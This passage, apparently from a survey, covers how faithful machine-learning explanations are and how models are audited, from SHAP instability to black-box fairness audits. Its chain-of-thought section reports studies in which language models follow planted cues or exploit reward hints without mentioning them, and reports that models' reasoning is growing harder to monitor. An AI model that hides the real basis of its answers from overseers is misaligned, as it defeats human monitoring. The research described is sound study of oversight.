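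The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that training can produce models that rank two collinear features in opposite orders. The conclusion follows in four lines, so the important question is when the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it holds when the features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither. In real data, income and savings are correlated but not interchangeable, so a lender would have to retrain its model several times to find out whether the assumption holds for them.

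Caraker and colleagues checked their work in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. While writing the formalisation, which contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, they found two contradictions in their original axioms. The impossibility theorem uses none of the axioms, but the quantitative results depend on them, and Lean cannot check whether the axioms describe real models. One of these results concerns gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees trained in sequence. It is a formula for how strongly such models favour one of two collinear features. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a factor of 5.26, but the factor in simulations was between 1.30 and 2.49, depending on tree depth.

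The remedy proposed by Caraker and colleagues, DASH, gives up completeness. It trains several models from different random seeds, averages the sizes of their SHAP values, and reports a tie between features it cannot separate. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of models. Caraker and colleagues state that 25 models bring the rate at which two features swap places below 1%, but the rate was higher in their own experiments. On simulated data, 25 models reduced it from 16–19% to 3–4%. For one pair of tumour measurements, it was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50.

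Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know which features predict repayment in general. It suits a refused applicant less well, because at least 24 of the 25 models had no part in her refusal. The theorem still allows a faithful ranking for the one model that did.

### Worst cases and trained models

These theorems concern whole classes of models, whereas a lender uses one trained model. The proof about gradients relies on contrived functions that bend sharply around a single applicant, and most trained models may not do this. But Günther and colleagues also show a random forest (an average of many decision trees) whose decision reverts a very short distance from the counterfactual.

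Their test also requires certainty, which makes it too strict for some purposes. The anchor "income of at least 0.45" had a precision of 95.2% on the toy network, but the test classes it as uninformative for deep trees because any finite list of applicants could fall among the exceptions. Someone who predicts that the network will approve a random applicant who meets the rule will still be right 95.2% of the time. This is useful statistical information, of the kind conformal prediction provides. Günther and colleagues leave such high-probability reasoning to future research. Their results cover only tabular data, so they leave text and language models to future research too.

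Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They then used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to a tenth of its range, would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

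The tabular results are harder to dismiss than the image results, because the image tests treated single pixels as features and few people ask what one pixel does. SHAP compares an applicant with a whole population, so it is not well suited to questions about small changes, but people use it for them. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

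Unstable rankings are common in practice too. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. One such pair is enough for a dataset to count, so the share depends heavily on the number of features. It was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

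Despite the negative results, explanations are still useful for suggesting what to test, as when LIME highlighted the word "Posting". But an explanation is a weak basis for a conclusion about another person's case unless the provider also states, and preferably proves, how simple the model is around that case.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set S of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features do. In symbols,

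F(x′) = F(x) for every permitted x′ that agrees with x on all features in S,

where F is the decision. The set of all features always qualifies, so researchers look for smaller ones. A reason is minimal if removing any feature from it breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other reason has fewer features.

Both scores in the toy network range from 0 to 1. For the applicant at (0.8, 0.4), income alone is a sufficient reason for approval, because the network's output cannot fall below 1.6 while her income stays the same. An applicant at (0.7, 1) has two minimal reasons, income alone and savings alone. Either score can change without affecting her approval if the other stays fixed, but the network may refuse her if both change. A program therefore cannot find a sufficient reason by testing each feature separately and discarding all those that seem irrelevant.

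The usual procedure, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes, removes features one at a time and uses a verifier to check after each removal whether the guarantee still holds. The result is minimal but depends on the order of removal. Finding the smallest possible reason is harder. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even for models that only add up the outputs of small networks that each take a few features as input. Theorists believe Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

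Computing a reason takes a long time for large networks. The largest network tested in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) was an image classifier with 230,000 ReLU neurons and 17 million parameters. With the verifier limited to 60 seconds per query, computing a reason under the standard definition took about 45 minutes for a handwritten digit on a smaller network and over seven hours for a colour photograph on the largest.

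These long runs produced little of value, because a feature has to stay in the reason if the verifier runs out of time. On the largest network, a digit's reason contained 452 of 784 pixels on average, all of them undecided. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the undecided pixels from those that can change the decision, and let the undecided ones vary in later queries. The reason for a digit then had 457 pixels, and the verifier had found a changed decision for 207 of them. The calculation took 74 minutes instead of almost four hours.

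*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by removing many features at once. It uses CROWN's linear bounds to calculate the worst effect each feature could have, and removes a group only if the combined effect cannot change the decision. This produced the first reasons of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, though loose bounds can leave unnecessary features in. The task is much easier for simpler models, such as networks that process each feature separately and add up the results. For these networks, *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of verifier queries from linear or exponential to logarithmic. This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, because their structure makes explanations easier to prove as well as to read.

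The meaning of a sufficient reason depends on the permitted changes, which are often small. If each score may move by only 0.25, the minimal reason for the approval at (0.8, 0.4) is the empty set, because no permitted change leads to a refusal. A reader may also learn little about other people from a reason. If income is continuous, practically nobody else has an income of exactly 0.8, so a guarantee for that one value fails the test of Günther and colleagues unless the reader knows more about the model. A proved range, such as "everyone with an income of at least 0.5 is approved", passes the test.

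### Regions where an explanation holds

In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024), Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues look for such ranges using only queries to the model. They start with an existing explanation, such as a linear formula from LIME, and a minimum fidelity. Their program searches for the largest box around the input in which the explanation meets that minimum everywhere. It queries points in a box, enlarges the box if they all pass, and shrinks it if one fails. The most elaborate version concentrates its queries around the points where fidelity has been lowest so far.

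For the applicant at (0.8, 0.4), the explanation "the score is twice the income" is exact as long as savings do not exceed income. If the reader accepts an error of 0.1, it holds in a box that extends 0.25 in each direction. In a box that extends 0.3, it fails only in one corner, which makes up 1.4% of the area. A hundred uniformly random queries would all miss that corner about 25% of the time, in which case the program would wrongly certify the box. With 500 queries, the chance of missing it is about 0.1%.

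More generally, if the bad points fill a share p of the box, Q uniform queries miss them all with probability at most e^(−Qp). The user does not know p, and with many features a bad corner can be a tiny share of the box. This guarantee is therefore weaker than the one from randomised smoothing, which does not depend on such an unknown, but it applies to the original model rather than a smoothed copy. The user sets the number of queries in advance, and the size of the network affects only how long each query takes.

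### Proofs based on a model's mechanism

Understanding how a network works internally can shorten a proof about its performance. Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of applicants the toy network approves if all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Testing a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 applicants takes a million runs and gives an approximate answer. If the auditor has worked out that the network computes a + max(a, b), they can calculate the exact answer, 62.5%, from the area of a square with one piece missing.

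In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, using 102 proof strategies of different lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the parts of the weights in which they found no structure. In a short proof, they had to assume the worst about each of these parts, and those assumptions added up until the bound was of little use.

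Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, in about a third of the time that testing every input would take. Earlier accounts of how such networks work yielded no useful bound on accuracy, which showed that they were incomplete. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, however, so an auditor could test them all. Large language models have too many inputs to test exhaustively, but a proof would also be harder because it would have to allow for far more unexplained structure.

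## Testing whether explanations are faithful

Most explanations come without a proof, so researchers test whether they are faithful, meaning whether they reflect what the model computes. The usual approach is to change the input or the model and see whether the output responds as the explanation implies. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, how coherent and understandable people find an explanation, and from utility, how much it helps them achieve a goal. An explanation can have one of these qualities without the others. For example, most refused applicants would find "your income is too low" plausible even if the model had relied on their postcode.

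### Removing features

Suppose an explanation names income as the reason why the toy network gave a score of 1.6 to the applicant with income 0.8 and savings 0.4. A tester can remove her income by setting it to zero, or keep her income and remove everything else. Let R be the set of features that the explanation names, x∖R the input without them, and x_R the input with only them. Two common measures are

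comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x_R).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should preserve it. For income, comprehensiveness is 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2 and sufficiency is 1.6 − 1.6 = 0, the best possible value here. For savings, comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 1.2. This test is much weaker than proving a sufficient reason, because it tries only one value for each of the other features.

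Deletion and insertion tests evaluate a whole ranking. A deletion test removes features one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the drop in the score:

deletion = 1/(L + 1) · Σ [s(x) − s(x∖S_k)], for k = 0 to L,

where S_k contains the k highest-ranked features. An insertion test starts from an empty input, restores features in the same order, and averages the score. If income comes first, the toy network's deletion result is 0.93 and its insertion result is 1.07. If savings come first, they are 0.53 and 0.67. Higher is better on both tests, so both favour income. But gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME all rank income first for this applicant, so they all get the same results although their numbers differ.

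Infidelity tests the numbers themselves. The tester lowers the features by random amounts I, uses the attributions φ to predict the drop in the score, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²].

Here φ has to be a rate per unit of each feature. The gradient (2, 0) is already a rate. The Shapley values 1.4 and 0.2 are contributions, so we divide them by the applicant's scores to get rates of 1.75 and 0.5. The tester also has to choose the perturbations. The table compares removing one randomly chosen score with lowering it by 0.1.

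| Explanation | Infidelity, one score removed | Infidelity, one score lowered by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.08 | 0 |
| Shapley values from (0, 0) | 0.04 | 0.0016 |

Lower infidelity is better, so Shapley values score better with large changes and the gradient scores better with small ones. A provider that reports only "low infidelity" has therefore left out the size of the changes, which determined the result.

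### Unnatural inputs and retraining

All of these tests run the model on inputs that may never occur. Suppose no past applicant had an income below 0.2, so training never determined what the network should output at an income of zero. A second network could agree with the first on every real applicant but output 1.6 whenever income is zero and savings are 0.4. For our applicant, the comprehensiveness of income would then be 0 instead of 1.2, although income matters just as much as in the first network for everyone who might actually apply.

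The same problem arises when a tester blacks out part of a photograph or deletes words from a sentence. The model's score may fall because the removed part was important or because the altered input is unusual. Madsen and colleagues therefore call an attribution faithful only if its predictions match the observed effects of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and the intervention is of a kind the model encountered in training. Many removal tests check only the first condition. They can also favour explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, which remove features in a similar way and so depend on the same unusual inputs.

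Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem by retraining. They removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network failed almost completely, but a retrained one still classified more than 60% of the images correctly. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the images' unfamiliar appearance rather than a lack of information. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random.

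However, the retrained network is a different model. Suppose again that income and savings are almost equal for all applicants and that the lender's network computes 2a, using only income. After the tester removes income, a retrained network can use savings instead and lose almost no accuracy, so the test would rate income as unimportant to the lender's network. The test measures whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, but faithfulness depends on which features a particular model uses. Removing part of an image can also add information. For example, a network can recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class.

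Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing features. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked words, so text with a masked word is a normal input for it. This satisfies their second condition, but only people who build the model can do it. It also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If two words carry the same information, masking either one may change nothing, so a tester who masks one word at a time could conclude that neither matters.

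### Randomising the model's weights

If replacing a model's weights with random numbers leaves an explanation unchanged, the explanation cannot depend much on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test saliency maps, which are images that highlight the pixels with the largest attributions. They randomised the layers of image classifiers one after another, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

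When the network's higher layers were made random, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network, changed as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation to produce sharper pictures, hardly changed. They looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a model. Such maps can mislead because one that traces the outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the label "dog".

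Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the test's results may come from the chosen tasks rather than the methods. For example, when the images are handwritten digits on a black background, gradient times input gives every black pixel an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit survives randomisation even if the attributions within it change completely.

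Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. First, when the tester randomises only the upper layers, strong signals from the lower layers are still likely to have a large effect on the output, so even a faithful map should keep some of its structure. Second, uninformative, noisy maps score very well on the test because they change so much. The test can therefore help find methods that may ignore the model, but a good result is weak evidence of faithfulness, and the size of the change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

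### Models with a known flaw

An explanation is easier to judge when the tester already knows what the model relies on. The tester can arrange this by adding a cue, such as a small tag, to all training images of one class and then confirming that the trained network relies on the cue. A good explanation should highlight the cue.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three kinds of method reveal a model's reliance on spurious cues: feature attributions, methods that measure a model's use of human concepts, and methods that find influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the person using them did not know which cue to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it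 did not. Both results matter to auditors, who usually do not know in advance what is wrong with a model.

An explanation method that detects a planted flaw, such as a tag in the corner, may still miss real flaws, which are often less distinct. The tester also has to decide what it means to rely on a feature. For example, a test would mark conditional Shapley values as wrong for crediting savings under the formula 2a, which doesn't include savings, although those values are meant to reflect what can be inferred about the output from savings.

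### When the criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The proof uses a model with four yes-or-no features and three attributions for the same output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness evaluate only the two highest-ranked features.

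| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution is best on one criterion. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, yet its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

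This proof shows that conflicts are possible, but Shanklin and colleagues did not measure how often they occur on real models. They cite earlier experiments that suggest the problem occurs in practice. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychology to measures of saliency maps and found that the measures did not capture the same quantity. Another group concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

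Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single criterion is correct in general, because the word "faithful" leaves open what a reader should take an explanation to mean. An attribution may predict how the output will change, rank the features, or select the most important ones. They break each of eight existing criteria into three components: which inputs to compare, how to assess the response, and how to combine the results. They recommend that anyone reporting a faithfulness result state all three and justify them for the intended use.

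US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice giving the principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, calculated by comparing the refused applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell people where they fell short of it. The Wells Fargo researchers allowed this option, but their illustration used a much stronger profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

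It is less clear that Shapley values are the right choice for these notices. Suppose a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy card use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. If the card-use figure was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone can fail too. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two problems is present, an applicant with both gains nothing by fixing only one, so this ranking gives neither any weight.

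This argument is convincing up to a point, but following it makes faithfulness results easier to manipulate. A provider that can choose among eight criteria, and among many perturbations for each, can probably find a combination that favours its explanation. Stating the choices helps outsiders notice this, and fixing them before seeing the results would prevent it.

### Whether explanations help people

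Another kind of test measures whether people do a task better when given explanations. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The effect is large, but the study had no control group and the snow was easy to recognise once highlighted.

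The results were less encouraging when people had to recognise several kinds of fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to assess dog-breed classifiers, some of which had defects such as random weights in the last layer or training on wrong labels. Participants saw each model's predictions and attributions. They mostly failed to identify defective models from the attributions and relied instead on whether the predicted breeds looked right.

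Explanations also seldom help people predict a model's output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 29 students predict the outputs of models for text and tables before and after seeing explanations, and collected more than 2,100 responses. They left explanations out of the final test questions so that the explanations could not give away the answers. Of the five methods tested, LIME improved predictions on tables by about 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar examples helped people predict how a model would respond to a changed input. Hase and Bansal found no clear evidence of a benefit in most other cases. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is another reason not to choose methods by intuition.

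Making the model itself readable has mixed effects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. People who could see a simple model's few features and weights were better at predicting its output, but no better at deciding when to follow it. Seeing the internals also made them less likely to correct the model's large errors, apparently because they had too much information to process. This shows that a readable model does not protect users from its mistakes, but it does not refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, since experts can still check them in advance.

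These human tests do not measure faithfulness directly, because an unfaithful explanation may happen to help with a particular task and a faithful one may be too complicated to use. But a faithful explanation that nobody can use has little value to someone who wants to find faults in a model.

### Whether a language model's reasoning mentions its real reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, a practice known as chain of thought. The text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but training does not force the model to compute the answer in the way that the text describes. To check a particular case, testers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once normally and once with a cue that points to one option. If the answer changes to that option, the cue probably influenced it. The tester then reads the reasoning and calculates

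mention rate = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the cue) / (all answers that changed to the suggested option).

Some answers change by chance because models usually generate text with some randomness, so careful testers correct for this.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used such cues in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always A. On 13 reasoning tasks, the cues lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer suggested by a cue, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave ordinary-sounding reasons for the wrong answer.

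Models trained to reason at length did better, but still usually didn't mention the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried six kinds of cue, including a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer and a file that contained the answer in its metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the relevant cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained a model on tasks where a cue revealed which answer would earn a reward. The model learned to use the cue in more than 99% of cases, but in most of these tasks it mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

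Written reasoning can still be useful for oversight when the mention rate is low. A model can follow a simple cue without writing anything down, and the text may then be a justification added afterwards. It can't do this on a hard problem if it needs the text as working memory. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making the cues so complicated that models had to work through them in writing. The models then almost always revealed that they were using the cue. A high mention rate is also limited evidence, because a model that mentions a planted cue may still leave out influences that the tester did not plant.

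The reassuring part of METR's result depends on models needing to write out their reasoning, and that need is decreasing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than the institute's researchers had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the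 long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. If so, developers cannot preserve readable reasoning just by being careful in the later stages of training. Lindsey notes that OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Explanations of internal activity

Overseers can also try to explain a model's internal activity. At any one layer of a language model, this activity is a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a small selection of patterns:

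h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

Each d is a direction, or pattern of activity, each z is the strength of that pattern, and c is a constant. Training keeps the error small while forcing most z values to be zero for any given text. Researchers call the patterns features and usually label them by reading the texts that activate them most strongly. A feature that is active in film reviews with words like "superb" might get the label "praise". The label only describes when the feature is active, so it does not show that the model uses the feature to produce its answer.

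In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP can identify the features that matter. They used GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one of its layers. They trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using these features, and applied SHAP to the probes. To measure real effects, they increased 116 features one at a time inside GPT-2 and recorded how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. They then compared these changes with the SHAP values.

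| Method | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

SHAP was thus only slightly informative about how much a feature mattered, and neither of its correlations for direction was statistically significant. On the neural-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

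The poor result for direction is partly due to the experiment's design. For a linear probe, the average SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the test sentences and in a background sample. Xie and Al-Moubayed drew both groups at random from the same dataset, so the difference is close to zero and its sign is largely random. SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this problem. Their average correlation with the direction of the effect, among active features, was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network, which is better than chance but still weak. Another problem is that SHAP explained the probes, while the experiment measured effects on GPT-2's own output. Some of the mismatch may arise because a probe uses information that GPT-2 does not, in which case SHAP could still be faithful to the probe.

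Xie and Al-Moubayed also used 100 pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, a feature whose activity had changed got a higher SHAP score than an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52%, close to chance, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of these edits. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A method with this weakness could help an auditor find a cue that is present but would be little help in explaining the effect of missing information.

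The features themselves are also uncertain. Madsen and colleagues cite 2026 research in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features, and random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some common tests, including changing the model's behaviour by editing features. Success on such a test therefore does not by itself show that training has found the units the model computes with.

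Other methods translate internal activity directly into words. The Jacobian lens estimates how activity in a middle layer would affect the model's later output and lists the words it would make more likely. The Jacobian is a table of gradients, which the method averages over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to spoil this average. Their improved version groups similar activity, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. For example, a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas might represent "Texas" internally without writing it. Anthropic has also trained language models, which it calls activation oracles, to answer questions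 in plain language about their own internal activity.

These translations are also post-hoc explanations, and a fluent one can be wrong. A model trained to describe internal activity might guess from the topic and produce a sensible answer that does not reflect the computation. Researchers can test for this by changing the activity and checking whether the description changes to match, or by using models with a known secret, as some auditors do. Lindsey considers translation into text one of the more tractable approaches, and Anthropic already uses such tools in the monitors for its deployed models. But his team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

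## Auditing by queries alone

An auditor who does not trust a provider's explanations can ignore them and test the system's decisions instead. With black-box access, the auditor submits a sample of cases and uses the answers to estimate a property of the whole system. Sampling error limits the precision of this estimate even if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider can also falsify its answers or change the model after the audit.

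### How many queries an audit needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know a lender's demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. It draws n applicants at random from each group and sends them to the model. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With 200 applicants per group and approval rates near one half, the margin of error on the measured gap in approval rates is about ±0.10. A measured gap of 0.08 could then reflect a true gap of zero or of 0.18. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, reducing it to ±0.02 takes about 4,800 applicants per group, or about 1,700 if both approval rates are near 10%. Unequal group sizes widen the margin. If only 40 of 400 applicants belong to one group, it grows from ±0.10 to ±0.16.

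The formula also assumes that the sample resembles the people the system serves. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a sample is hard for a single auditor to get. Real job applications and patient records are confidential, public test sets may not be representative, and every query to a commercial system costs money.

### Choosing each query in light of earlier answers

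An auditor who knows the type of model may need far fewer queries. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose income score exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1. The auditor asks about an applicant at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten queries narrow the threshold to an interval about 0.001 wide. If no more than 1% of either group has an income score in that interval, the auditor can calculate the gap to within one percentage point from population data, without further queries.

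Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) extended this idea to any known class of models. Their auditor tracks every model in the class that is consistent with the answers so far. It chooses each query to minimise the number of further queries needed in the worst case. It stops when the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models differ by at most 2ε, and reports the midpoint, which is within ε of the truth. Finding the best query is computationally intractable in general, so they also designed a practical version. It guesses a model, finds the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those that match the guess on the applicants chosen so far, and queries applicants on whom either differs from the guess.

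The savings are largest for simple models and precise estimates. For a linear model with d features and groups that follow known bell curves, the number of queries grows roughly with d or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, where ε is the margin of error. By the paper's count, a linear model with 20 features needs fewer than 600 queries per group for a margin of ±0.02, compared with 4,800 for random sampling. The advantage disappears with thousands of features.

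An auditor who finds a lender's threshold also learns the lender's trade secret. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) addresses this problem with queries that each contain one person from every protected group. The auditor never sees the model's absolute predictions, which makes the model harder to copy.

### When the provider recognises the audit

Auditors usually have to notify a platform before they begin, as Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. The provider may then be able to tell audit queries from ordinary ones.

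Meta used such knowledge in Japan, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2025) published. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of ads on Facebook and Instagram, to see how many scams they could find. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Internal documents show that its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. After a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week and none on the last four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule, and Meta added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for other countries.

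Meta's spokesman replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted ads, since the search results were true and some users were better off. But the regulators were using the searches to estimate how common scams were on the whole platform, and the searches were no longer useful for that once Meta had cleaned up the results for those particular words.

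A provider can also lie. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues calculate how few answers it needs to change. Changing one answer in a group of 200 moves that group's approval rate by 0.005, so in a balanced audit of 400 applicants, a provider can hide a disparity of 0.01 by changing two answers. To reduce the gap by g, a provider must change at least g × n answers, where n is the number of applicants in the smaller group, so unbalanced audits are easier to manipulate.

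To catch such changes, the auditor can include k check queries, whose true answers it already knows, for example because it used the lender's public website as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each check query has a probability q of going unrecognised, then

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 20 check queries that the provider never recognises, the chance of catching at least one change when there are two in every 400 is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. The table gives the same calculation for larger disparities.

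| Disparity hidden | Answers changed, of 400 | Caught by 5 checks | Caught by 20 checks | Caught by 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 12% | 40% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 20 | 23% | 64% | 92% |

A disparity of 0.01 is only a tenth of the sampling margin in an audit of this size, so hiding it matters only if the regulator applies a strict pass mark. But a larger audit doesn't make the hiding easier to detect. With 4,800 applicants per group, hiding 0.01 takes 48 changes, still 0.5% of the answers, and 20 check queries still catch one only about 10% of the time. The auditor needs more answers that it can verify independently, which are more expensive to obtain than the others.

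### Changing the model after the audit

Even if every answer is true, the audit's result applies only to the model that gave those answers. In a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm changed without notice while researchers were studying it.

Yan and Zhang defined this problem formally. They assume that the provider may change its decisions about anyone the auditor did not query, but must keep the answers it gave because the auditor could repeat the queries. They call an audit manipulation-proof if every model in the class that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the auditor's estimate. Guaranteeing this can be much harder than estimating the current model's gap. In one of their examples, a handful of random queries usually estimates the gap to within 0.25, however large the population is, but a manipulation-proof audit at the same precision has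 to query about half of one group.

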